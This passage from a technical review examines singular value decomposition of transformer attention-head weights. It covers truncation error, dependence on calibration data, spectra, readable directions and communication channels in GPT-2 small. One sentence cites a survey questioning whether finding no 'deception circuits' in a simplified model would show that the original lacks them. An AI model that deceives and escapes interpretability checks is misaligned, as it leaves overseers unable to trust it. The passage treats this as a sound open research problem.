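The SVD of W_QK depends only on the weights, so it cannot overfit to a sample of text. Its worst-case bound on the score error holds for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Projecting onto the directions with the largest activations in a sample offers no comparable guarantee, because a direction that the sample never uses may have a very large singular value in the weights.

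In practice the guarantee is too weak to settle the choice of k, because a tight bound would usually mean keeping too many directions for a short explanation. Researchers usually pick a k at which the truncated head still behaves well on some text, and the sample comes back in through that check. (The proofs for the model that finds the largest number escape this, since they cover every possible input.)

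Both methods can pass the check and then fail. In an invented example, a head has three singular terms, each of which contributes its singular value times the product of the query's and key's components.

| Term | Singular value | Product of components, familiar text | Product of components, new text | Contribution to score, familiar text | Contribution to score, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
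| A | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose we keep two terms. Truncating by singular value drops C, which introduces an error of 1 in a score of 9.5 on familiar text and 6 in a score of 24 on new text. Keeping the terms that contribute most on familiar text drops B instead, which introduces an error of 0.5 on familiar text and 10 on new text. The data-based choice is therefore more accurate on the familiar text used to check it but less accurate on new text. With other numbers, the weight-based choice could be worse on new text too, because a small singular value does not usefully limit how large the components may become.

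Compression research shows that a data-based choice can depend strongly on the sample. SVD-LLM, a widely used method, reweights each matrix by activations from a calibration text before truncating it. *FLRC* (2025) reports a test in which SVD-LLM removed 10% of Llama-3.2-3B after calibration on either WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) or C4 (general web text). Before compression, the model's perplexity was 7.81 on WikiText-2 and 11.33 on C4.

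| Calibration text | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 14.72 | 48.03 |
| C4 | 38.01 | 29.63 |

The results in both columns are much worse when the compression is calibrated on the other column's text, even though both texts are ordinary English prose. The method in *FLRC* narrows this gap but doesn't remove it. These experiments compress many matrices at once, so they can't show how much of the drop in performance comes from errors in the attention scores.

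*AA-SVD* (2026) notes that plain truncation of the weights, which ignores the data, often degrades a model severely because it treats all input directions equally. The method isn't fitted to any particular text, but its errors may be large on every text. One reason, according to *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025), is that the weights in some layers are not low-rank even where the activations are.

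*Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (Zhu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measured how sensitive LLaMA-7B was to each component of the reweighted SVD on different texts, without dropping any components. In the attention output matrix of one layer, the top components were important for both WikiText-2 and MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, but the importance of the smaller ones depended heavily on the dataset. This supports reading the largest directions as part of what a layer does on most inputs. It also makes the small directions hard to dismiss, because one that seems unimportant on encyclopedia articles may matter on mathematics.

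The dependence also appears within a single dataset. When Zhu and colleagues split WikiText-2 into blocks of 2,048 tokens, compression raised perplexity by a similar amount on most blocks, but it caused sharp spikes on a few blocks where the original model had none. These spikes would barely change the average over the dataset.

Some evidence suggests that leading weight directions can belong to a mechanism that generalises. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to continue repeated sequences. In training, the repeated segments had 10 to 19 tokens and some tokens were much more common than others. In the test, the segments had 25 tokens and all tokens were equally likely. Accuracy on the test sequences rose abruptly during training, just as the top ten directions that the first layer's W_OV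 writes to began to line up with the top ten that the second layer's W_QK reads from.

Song and colleagues measured the alignment by the cosine between the two best-matched directions in these subspaces, so a single shared direction would be enough for a high score. The result links the large singular directions to copying on unfamiliar input, but the measurement doesn't show whether ten directions, or three, would be enough for the copying.

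### Does agreement on familiar inputs count for anything?

Different matrices can match the same behaviour. In an example from outside attention, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trained matrices to translate a model's hidden state at one layer into the form it has at a later one. Truncating a trained full-rank matrix to rank 64 raised the KL divergence of the resulting predictions by 54%, whereas a matrix trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full-rank one. The matrix trained at rank 64 was therefore a different solution rather than a compressed copy of the full-rank one. The two need to agree only on the activations seen in training, and a new kind of input can produce activations on which they differ.

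In the closest later experiment to the bracket study, though not a replication of it, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of a single bracket type (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*). Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. The two rules give different answers for strings such as "())(", and the models disagreed about these strings.

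Li and colleagues then forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier token. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the new strings, scored by the nesting rule, changed substantially. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24, partly because the effect on familiar strings was close to zero in nearly every model. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Making attention uniform is much cruder than dropping a few singular directions, but a similar caution applies to truncation, since finding no damage on familiar text is weak evidence that the dropped part does nothing.

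In the same study, some heads consistently distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. This held even for a type of head that interfered with the rule, so that flattening its attention improved accuracy. A pattern can help to predict what a model will do without causing it, so a low-rank summary needs separate tests of whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs and whether it identifies the mechanism.

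In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a language model's internal features to predict whether its answers would be correct, on tasks that included symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. On unfamiliar inputs, features with a known causal role in the model's behaviour gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to cause. This more encouraging result is compatible with the bracket results because Huang and colleagues selected features for what they do in the model, while an SVD of activations selects the directions along which activations vary most.

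*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still lists the fidelity of simplified models as an open problem, including whether finding no "deception circuits" in a simplified model would show that the original has none. The bracket experiments suggest caution, since an SVD of ordinary activations is likely to drop a circuit that is active only in rare situations.

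*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the narrower problem that adding, removing or paraphrasing a few examples can change the circuit a researcher finds. It proposes guarantees that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the example set. Such a guarantee would help with choosing directions from a small sample, but it would not cover brackets nested far more deeply than any in the examples.

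## Singular values and directions read from trained weights

The failures in the previous section all involved a sample of text, which researchers used to choose the directions, check them, or both. Researchers can also study a head without any text by taking the SVD of its trained weights. The singular directions may show what the head reads and writes, and the singular values (the spectrum) show how its strength is divided among them.

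### Reading OV directions as words

Multiplying an output direction u_i of an OV matrix by the unembedding matrix gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens may share a theme. In 2022, researchers tried this on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. In one head of layer 22, the top tokens were about writing for the second direction, recording for the third and fourth, journals and reading for the fifth and sixth, and social media for the seventh. Many heads in late layers similarly had a broad topic, with a narrower one for each direction.

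The researchers judged 70–80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers to be interpretable. However, they counted directions systematically only in MLP matrices, and relied on examples and general impressions for attention heads. For the MLP count, they spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand, accepting a direction if at least 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They then had GPT-3 label the top 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2 and used a second prompt to check each label, and about 70–80% passed.

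Manual inspection and GPT-3 labeling gave different results for which directions were readable. In manual inspection, the first direction usually looked meaningless, the middle ones were the clearest, and the later ones became less clear. GPT-3 labeled about the same share of directions as readable at every position in the top 30. It also tended to give themes to meaningless lists, which the second prompt only partly corrected.

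As a control, the researchers decomposed random matrices and found no themes. This shows that the themes come from training, but not that the SVD finds the right directions. If everything a head writes concerns organisations, a random mixture of its leading directions would probably also give a list of organisations. A better test would compare the singular directions with random rotations of them. It would be especially useful where singular values are nearly equal, because the SVD's choice of directions is then partly arbitrary.

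The top OV direction often had the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. A rank-one truncation then keeps one of the least informative directions to read, though that direction may still do something useful. The two ends of a direction can also have separate meanings. In one head, a direction had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other, so dropping it would remove both. The sign of the attended token's component along v_i determines which set of words the head promotes.

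The method worked much less well on QK matrices and in early layers. The researchers suggested that QK matrices often deal with syntax or relations between tokens, regardless of which tokens they are. Another possible reason is that the unembedding is suited to vectors at the end of the model. An early head may write a direction that only a later layer reads, and that direction needn't resemble any token. An unreadable word list is therefore weak evidence that a direction has no function.

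### Flat spectra and the missing cut-off

The same researchers plotted the singular values of an OV matrix and took their slow decline up to rank 64 as some evidence that the head uses most of its available space. A commenter objected that the plot included the singular values beyond the 64th, which are zero apart from rounding error. Fitting these tiny values on a logarithmic axis made the first 64 look almost level, and the commenter thought the first few were far larger than the rest. A new plot that stopped at 64 showed a roughly exponential decline, with a steeper drop at the start.

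An exponential decline can look slow or fast depending on the axis. If 64 singular values fall exponentially from 10 to 1, they form a gentle straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis they drop quickly and then level off. The squared Frobenius norm is spread unevenly across them, with 52% in the top 10, but the matrix is not close to low-rank, since it takes 31 values to reach 90%.

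*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) measured the spectra of QK matrices in five language models. This work is separate from Lee and colleagues' work on contrastive covariances. The table gives the median number of singular directions needed to keep a given share of the squared Frobenius norm in three of the models.

| Share kept | GPT-2 small (head size 64) | LLaMA-3.2-1B (head size 64) | Mistral-7B (head size 128) |
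|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 29 | 50 |
| 90% | 49 | 38 | 66 |
| 95% | 55 | 44 | 80 |
| 99% | 61 | 54 | 102 |

Lee calls these spectra flat, which is a slight exaggeration. If all the singular values were equal, reaching 90% would take 58 directions out of 64, or 116 out of 128. But no small group dominates either, since the top direction holds only 4–6% of the squared norm in the median head of each model. (The abstract gives the number of heads as 5,888, while the counts listed for the five models add up to 2,928.)

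A spectrum like this has no natural place to cut. In GPT-2 small, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% raises k from 40 to 55, and no direction matters much less than the one before it. The researcher has to choose k by some other criterion, such as a conventional percentage or a behavioural test. In the model that finds the largest of four numbers, by contrast, the first singular value is so far above the second that any reasonable threshold gives k = 1.

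*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports similar results for the separate query, key, value and output matrices of GPT-2 small. All have rank 64, and their average effective rank, a continuous measure that is highest when all singular values are equal, is close to 64, although some heads fall well below it. Because the factors are not unique, these figures are less informative about the heads than the spectra of the products are.

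Attention scores on real text have much steeper spectra. Lee took 256 tokens from each of five books, computed every head's scores, subtracted each query's average score and decomposed the result. In the median head, 2 to 11 components held 90% of the variance, depending on the model. A head can therefore have many directions of similar strength but use only a few on a given passage. Lee concludes that the few useful directions change with every text, which would rule out a fixed truncation. The evidence doesn't establish this, because Lee counted the components for each text but didn't check whether different texts use the same ones.

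Even on a single text, a few components can fail to reproduce the attention pattern despite a steep score spectrum. Ten components kept 90–98% of the variance in the scores, but the median total variation was about 0.16 to 0.23, so around a fifth of the attention moved. With 20 components, the median was 0.09 to 0.15. In a model such as GPT-2, no rank-10 truncation of the weights can have a smaller squared error in the centred scores on that text than these ten components. A rank-10 QK matrix produces a score matrix of rank at most 10, subtracting each query's average cannot raise that rank, and by the Eckart–Young theorem the top ten components have the smallest squared error of any matrix of rank at most 10.

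One taxonomy also uses spectra to classify heads, in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-2, Mistral and Llama 3 families. It scales each QK matrix's squared singular values to an average of 1 and groups heads whose values have similar distributions. Each group's average distribution is close to a gamma distribution, which has a shape and a scale parameter. Since the average is fixed at 1, the shape parameter alone nearly determines the curve. It ranges from low, when a few singular values are much larger than the rest, to high, when they are nearly equal. The classification takes little compute because it needs no text, but the study uses six groups to make the plots easier to read and does not test whether heads in the same group do similar things.

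### Pairs of directions in vision models

Vision transformers take image patches as tokens, so researchers can also interpret QK directions by looking at images. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* shows each patch's component along u_i in one colour and its component along v_i in another, to reveal which parts of the image the pair of singular directions connects. Many pairs linked related objects, parts of one object, or an object and its background. As with the word lists, the evidence for what a pair means is that people recognise a pattern.

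The same work also uses the directions for a numerical measure. If u_i and v_i point the same way, that term raises the scores between similar tokens, and if they are perpendicular it connects different kinds of content. Averaging the cosine u_i · v_i over all directions, weighted by singular value, gives

Σ_i σ_i (u_i · v_i) / Σ_i σ_i = tr(W_QK) / Σ_i σ_i.

This measure can be computed without the singular vectors, so it avoids the problem of nearly equal singular values. In most of the 16 models, it was high in early layers and fell in deeper ones, in some cases to about zero. In several models trained without labels or with a teacher model, it rose again near the last layer.

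Attention patterns showed a broadly similar trend on 2,001 images, each containing several similar objects and one odd one out. In early layers, patches attended mostly to objects of their own kind, and in later layers they attended more to the background and to other objects. This agreement supports the average over a whole QK matrix, but it doesn't confirm the interpretation of any particular pair.

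The weighted average assumes that directions with larger singular values contribute more to the scores. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measures how much each direction contributes on actual images. In a vision transformer trained with labels, a few of the top singular directions account for most of the interaction between queries and keys, which is consistent with the assumption.

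### Heads with more than one behaviour

A low-rank summary is easier to interpret if the head does one thing. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking this on a broad sample of text. The tool shows which tokens a head attends to and splits individual attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. It also makes low-rank projections, but Luger and colleagues treat these as one view among several because they regard heads as high-rank objects.

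The tool computes its projections from activations, not from the SVD of the weights. For each head, it selects the query–key pairs for which the head writes the longest vectors, then runs principal component analysis (PCA) separately on the queries, the keys and the written vectors. Separate clusters in the first few components suggest separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues use PCA only to generate hypotheses, because a direction can clearly separate two clusters without affecting the attention score. The query and key plots also depend on the arbitrary choice of W_Q and W_K, but the plot of the written vectors does not.

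One of their cases is an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Earlier work on how the model decides where to break lines found that this head helps to compute the width of the current line. On broad data, the head also does two unrelated things. The model splits years into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It does the same for long words that the model splits into pieces. The three behaviours form separate clusters in all three PCA plots.

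A researcher who chose directions from line-breaking text would have had no reason to keep the ones the head uses for years or split words. Even the broad sample did not fully capture how the head handles years. The examples and feature contributions suggested that the behaviour covers 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

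PCA was less useful for another head, whose activations formed one continuous cloud in the plots. This head helps the model select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Its key matrix moved several features for relevant content close together, although these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. If the matrix mapped them all to exactly the same key direction, the SVD could combine them into one key-side singular vector, and none of the individual features would be visible in it.

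Luger and colleagues think this head probably has a single behaviour that may need many dimensions. They suspect that a sum of rank-one heads can't approximate every real head well. Most behaviours may fit in two to six dimensions, or some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. Copying is an example of the latter on the OV side, as in the model that finds the largest of four numbers. A head with a simple description can therefore have a high-rank matrix, and truncating the matrix to make it easier to list may make the head harder to describe.

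### Mechanisms that several heads share

The SVD and HeadVis's projections both work on one head at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes weight matrices without assuming that each mechanism belongs to a single head. Each matrix becomes a sum of rank-one parts plus a small remainder. The parts needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

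The method chooses the parts by their effect on the model's output. During training, a second network estimates how much each part matters at each token. Training favours decompositions in which few parts matter at once and removing any combination of the others leaves the output nearly unchanged. It also searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, so that two parts aren't judged unimportant merely because their effects cancel when both are removed. Unlike an SVD, the method requires running the model on text many times.

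Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each layer has six heads of size 128. They decomposed the query matrices of all six heads together, and likewise the key matrices. Leaving out the remainders and the rotary embeddings, the QK matrix of head h becomes

W_QK^h = Σ_{c,c'} (a_c^h · b_{c'}^h) q_c k_{c'}^T.

Here q_c is the residual-stream direction that query part c reads, and k_{c'} is the direction that key part c' reads. The vectors a_c^h and b_{c'}^h are what those parts write into the query and key spaces of head h. All heads in the layer share the directions q_c and k_{c'} and differ only in how strongly they combine these directions. An SVD, by contrast, gives each head its own set of perpendicular directions and pairs each u_i with exactly one v_i.

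In the second layer, only 15 query parts and 48 key parts had non-negligible average importance. If the model could work without the others, every QK matrix in that layer would have rank at most 15 instead of 128. The SVD of a single head might not reveal this low-rank structure, because the 15 directions needn't be perpendicular or have the largest singular values.

One of the query parts matters on 97% of tokens, and one of the key parts matters on almost all of them. Together they raise attention to recent tokens, especially the previous one. They are also the largest query and key parts in the layer, so size and importance coincide here. The effect is strongest in one head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but appears in most of the others too. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to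 them.

The same query part also combines with a key part that responds to punctuation and line breaks, which draws attention to the last of these. The toy model allowed only one partner per query feature, so it excluded this case. With two partners, the SVD of a head could merge them and mix recent tokens with punctuation.

On the OV side, the heads that attend to recent tokens seem to carry different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that these heads read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the data varies. The overlap was close to what random matrices would give, slightly lower for reading and slightly higher for writing. They call this weak evidence for distinct subspaces. Even random subspaces overlap, though. For two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream, a random vector from one has, on average, a sixth of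 its squared length in the other.

If heads share mechanisms in this way, truncating them separately can go wrong in two ways. Suppose that attention to the previous token is the twelfth-largest direction in each of six heads. Truncating one head to rank 10 might do little damage, because the other five still attend to that token. Truncating all six would remove the behaviour, even though each truncation looked harmless when tested alone. The second problem could arise if a researcher kept the clearest previous-token head in full and truncated the rest. The model would still attend to the previous token, but it could lose the information that the other heads carry from it.

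It is not yet clear how common such sharing is. The decomposition reproduces the small model only roughly. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with some estimated importance at each token, the model's average prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also failed under a longer search for damaging combinations. Luger and colleagues have no confirmed example in a large language model of a behaviour that several heads implement together and that is hard to see in any one of them. Attention to the previous token might not qualify, since one head shows it clearly.

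### Readable directions and used directions

A direction that gives a clear list of words may still play no part in what the model does. Nor does a large singular value guarantee an effect, since softmax cancels any term that adds the same amount to every score, as in the two-key example. To allow for this, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, rank the directions of a QK matrix by

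σ_i √(a_i b_i),

where a_i is the variance of the tokens' components along the query direction u_i and b_i is the variance along the key direction v_i. In experiments on seven models, truncating the layers that this score marked as redundant cost at most 1.75 points of F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100. Truncating the same number of other layers cost up to 50.

The score can also rank an important direction too low. It is zero whenever all queries have the same component along u_i, even though the term still affects attention if the keys differ. The main direction in the model that finds the largest of four numbers comes close to this case. Knowing that inputs vary along a direction is not enough to know its effect.

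A direction can also respond strongly on tokens where it makes no difference. In the small model, one query part responds to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs, such as "seem" and "appear". According to the importance estimates of Bushnaq and colleagues, the part usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. It can raise an attention score only if an earlier token supplies a matching key, and there is usually no such key when the verb follows "she" or "they". A researcher who looked only at the part's responses would probably conclude that it matters for all these verbs.

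## Experiments that keep or remove singular directions

Researchers can test whether a model uses a singular direction by altering that direction and observing how the model's behavior changes. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for the directions through which one head of GPT-2 small influences another, then removed or rescaled them. Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask that selects which of the model's singular directions to keep for a given task. In both studies, the directions that mattered often did not have the largest singular values.

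### Measuring the connection between two heads

A head affects a later head by writing something to the residual stream that the later one reads. Elhage and colleagues call this query, key or value composition, depending on which of the later head's vectors changes. A product of two matrices describes each connection. If A is the earlier head's OV matrix, and W_QK and W_OV belong to the later head, the product is

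- A^T W_QK for query composition,
- W_QK A for key composition,
- W_OV A for value composition.

The composition score is the Frobenius norm of the product divided by the norms of the two matrices. For query composition it is

c = ‖A^T W_QK‖_F / (‖A‖_F ‖W_QK‖_F).

The score lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the earlier head writes mostly along directions that the later head reads strongly. It had been useful in toy models, but Merullo and colleagues found it too noisy in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads known to interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore split one of the two matrices into its singular directions and scored each direction separately.

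The algebra explains why this helps. Each term of A has the form σ_i u_i v_i^T, and its score is

c_i = ‖u_i^T W_QK‖ / ‖W_QK‖_F,

because σ_i appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The v_i are orthogonal, so the score of the whole matrix satisfies

c² = Σ_i (σ_i² / ‖A‖_F²) c_i².

The whole matrix's score therefore averages over up to 64 directions, which can hide one strong connection. A random direction in GPT-2 small scores about 0.036 (1/√768). If 63 directions score 0.04, one scores 0.2, and all the singular values are equal, the whole matrix scores 0.047, which is hard to distinguish from the score of a head with no connection.

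Because σ_i cancels, a direction can score highly even if the head writes very little along it. The score still depends on the later head's singular values, since ‖u_i^T W_QK‖ is largest when u_i lines up with the directions where those values are large. The score could therefore miss a signal that the later head reads through a direction with a small singular value.

### Channels in GPT-2 small

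Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer. It is one of the name movers in the IOI circuit, and the S-inhibition heads that reduce its attention to the wrong name are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. In each of these four heads, one OV direction had a much higher query-composition score with head 9.9 than the head's other OV directions. In head 8.6, this was the third-largest direction, and its score was five standard deviations above the average.

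For value composition, Merullo and colleagues studied head 3.0, a duplicate-token head that passes information to the S-inhibition heads. On long sequences of random tokens with some repeats, the head's second- and third-largest singular directions separated the repeated tokens from the others quite well. Such low-dimensional connections are called communication channels.

They found no such channel for key composition. They tested the connection between head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, and head 5.5, an induction head. An induction head continues repeated patterns. After "A B … A", it attends to "B", which it can find because the previous-token head has marked "B" as following "A". No single direction of head 4.11 stood out. One possible reason is that this connection has to carry the identity of the previous token, and thousands of tokens don't fit along one or two directions,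 whereas the inhibition signal only has to indicate a position. But one pair of heads is too few to tell whether key composition usually needs many dimensions.

### Removing the channel, or everything else

To measure the inhibition signal, Merullo and colleagues took the attention that head 9.9 gives to the correct name and subtracted the attention it gives to the first mention of the other name. This inhibition score is 1 if all the attention goes to the correct name, 0 if both names get the same amount, and −1 if it all goes to the other name. In the unedited model it averages about 0.7.

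They then set the singular values of an OV matrix to zero one at a time. Removing the channel direction from a single S-inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7–14%, although removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. The reductions are small partly because the other S-inhibition heads still send their signals.

Another experiment did the opposite and kept only one OV direction in each S-inhibition head.

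| OV directions kept in each S-inhibition head | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.7 |
| Only the channel direction | 0.3 |
| Only the largest direction | 0.04 |

The standard rank-one truncation removes almost all of the inhibition, while a different rank-one approximation keeps over 40% of it. The comparison somewhat favours the channel directions, because Merullo and colleagues picked them partly for their effect on this score. The other directions also matter, since more than half of the inhibition disappears without them.

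However, the channel direction has the second-largest singular value in head 8.10, the third-largest in head 8.6 and the seventh-largest in head 7.9, so truncating each head to rank 7 would keep all three directions. The result is strong evidence against explaining these heads by their top direction alone, but only weak evidence against keeping the top ten.

A direction with a high composition score may also matter little for a particular task. Of all the directions in earlier heads, the largest direction of head 8.3 had the highest score for head 9.9. Head 8.3 is not part of the known IOI circuit, and removing this direction lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. The head seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In sentences like "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gives the noun about 35% of its attention, compared with about 5% when the verb doesn't suit the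 noun. When Merullo and colleagues added a large multiple of the direction to the residual stream, head 9.9's attention to the tokens that head 8.3 had attended to rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples.

### Steering the name mover

A single OV direction always writes along one line, so Merullo and colleagues could directly test what the channel from head 8.10 carries by replacing the head's entire output with a multiple of the channel direction. Nothing the head attended to could then influence the result. They ran the test on 100 IOI sentences in which the correct name comes first and 100 in which it comes second.

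One sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name and the other made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct, so the channel carries a position rather than a name. Adding vectors from the two-dimensional duplicate-token channel at one of the names had a similar effect, but random heads and other directions did not.

Steering a model along a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that changing activations in a subspace can produce a misleading effect. Merullo and colleagues therefore also exchanged the channel activations between pairs of nearly identical IOI sentences, which keeps the values within the range that the model produces. The exchange removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had reported 111.5% and 45.1% on these measures for a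 direction optimised for this task, and −8% and 0% for a baseline, so the directions found from the weights came fairly close to the optimised one.

Pythia-160M appears to have a similar channel. The one S-inhibition head identified in the model acts mainly through its third-largest singular direction. Adding that direction's rank-one matrix to the head at earlier stages of training strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting the matrix weakened it. But Merullo and colleagues could not compute query or key composition scores for Pythia because it uses rotary embeddings.

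### Recalling an item from a list

The same channels affect a task with more than two candidates. In the "laundry list" task, one sentence lists several objects to buy, and a second gives the order in which to buy them but stops before the last one, which the model has to supply. Merullo and colleagues made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer, and the model tended to choose the last object in the list whether or not it was correct.

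Rescaling one channel could shift head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object in the list. The researchers then varied the channels of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, trying every combination of 21 values for each. Head 9.9 attended to different list positions in different regions of this three-dimensional space of values. When the list had around nine or ten objects, the regions for the middle positions became small and began to break up.

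They also set the channels to a region that matched the position of the correct answer. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, it reached about 51%, roughly the unedited model's accuracy with four.

These gains show that the channels can direct the name mover to a position in a list. Because the researchers supplied the missing object's position, the gains are not evidence that the model got better at finding it. The crowded space plausibly explains the model's trouble with long lists, but it may not be the only cause. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also got worse as the lists grew, though more slowly, and Merullo and colleagues did not test whether those models use the same mechanism.

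### Learning which directions to keep

Finding these channels required knowing which heads to examine. Ahmad and colleagues instead let an optimiser choose directions throughout GPT-2 small. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of all 144 heads, along with the input and output matrices of the MLP layers, and gave every singular direction a mask value m_i between 0 and 1. The masked QK matrix of a head, for example, is

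Σ_i m_i σ_i u_i v_i^T.

The model's weights and singular vectors stay fixed, and training changes only the masks. It minimises

KL(P ‖ P_m) + λ Σ_i m_i,

where P and P_m are the next-token distributions of the original and masked models. The first term rewards faithfulness and the second rewards small masks. The weight λ was 0.00015.

They trained a separate set of masks for each of the IOI, greater-than and gender-pronoun tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. In the gender-pronoun task, it completes a sentence such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she".

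| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which the masked and original models have the same most likely token. The low value for greater-than, 0.33, is hard to interpret because any later year in the century is correct. If the model spreads its probability over many years, a small change can make a different correct year the most likely. The low score shows that the masked model often makes a different prediction, but not that it has lost the ability to compare years.

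The percentages cover the whole model, not just attention. The ranks of all its matrices add up to about 37,000 directions, half of them in MLP layers, so the 8.7% kept for IOI is around 3,200 directions. Ahmad and colleagues also report 98.66% sparsity for IOI. This is higher than the 91.3% removed because it includes directions whose singular values are zero in the original model, so it overstates how much the masks removed.

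The masks also rescale directions instead of only keeping or dropping them. A direction counts as kept if its mask is above 0.01, but a mask of 0.5 halves its singular value. The masked model is therefore not just the original with some directions removed.

### Learned choices and large singular values

According to Ahmad and colleagues, the learned selection gives a substantially lower KL divergence than keeping the largest directions or a random set. They refer to an appendix for the numbers, but the appendix does not contain them. The claim is plausible, since training optimises the masks for this measure and neither alternative uses it, but the size of the advantage is unknown.

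The appendix contains individual cases in which size and mask disagree. The table shows some OV directions from the gender-pronoun task. The input component is how much of the direction's input vector is present in what the head attends to.

| OV direction | Singular value | Tokens at the top | Input component, "he" prompts | Input component, "she" prompts | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in head 11.7 | 22.07 | herself, her | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.000013 |
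| Largest in head 10.9 | 9.15 | her, she | −0.273 | 0.652 | 1.00 |
| Second in head 9.7 | 8.87 | his, he | 0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| Seventh in head 11.8 | 6.52 | his, him | 0.134 | −0.412 | 1.00 |
| 31st in head 6.3 | 4.64 | they, them | −0.196 | −0.114 | 1.00 |

The first direction has by far the largest singular value and a clear list of feminine words, yet its mask is almost zero. Its input component is nearly the same on both kinds of prompt, so it doesn't help to distinguish them. A researcher couldn't have predicted this from its size or word list. Large directions can still be useful, as the second row shows.

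### What a mask near zero means

When Ahmad and colleagues mask an OV direction, they don't delete it. They replace its input with the input from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different correct answer. If z is what the head attends to on the original prompt and z' is the corresponding vector on the corrupted one, the head writes

Σ_i σ_i u_i (v_i · (m_i z + (1 − m_i) z')).

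A mask of zero therefore means that which of the two prompts the input comes from makes little difference. The large direction in head 11.7 writes a vector of length about 17 on both "he" and "she" prompts, so the swap hardly changes anything. Deleting the direction would remove that vector, which might well shift the balance between the two pronouns. The OV masks identify the directions that carry the difference between prompts, but the model may still need the others.

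A QK mask of zero, by contrast, deletes the direction without replacing it. Ahmad and colleagues chose this because mixing in corrupted inputs would combine several incompatible sets of scores in one softmax, and the optimiser might then mask useful directions. A QK direction can therefore have a low mask because softmax cancels its contribution, but not because its contribution is the same on two similar prompts.

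The sparsity figures therefore can't be read as matrix ranks. In a QK matrix, the number of nonzero masks is the rank of what remains. In an OV matrix, though, every direction still writes something, and what a direction with a mask of zero writes depends on a second prompt, which an ordinary run of the model doesn't have. The 8.7% for IOI combines both kinds of mask with those of the MLP layers, so it doesn't imply that the heads would still work with their matrices cut to 8.7% of their rank.

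### Inside the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues examined individual QK directions in head 9.6, another name mover. They describe three of them.

| QK direction in head 9.6 | Proposed role | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | Detects the first token of the text | 0.53 |
| Seventh | Separates names and objects from actions | 0.64 |
| 28th | Highlights names, especially when first mentioned | 0.97 |

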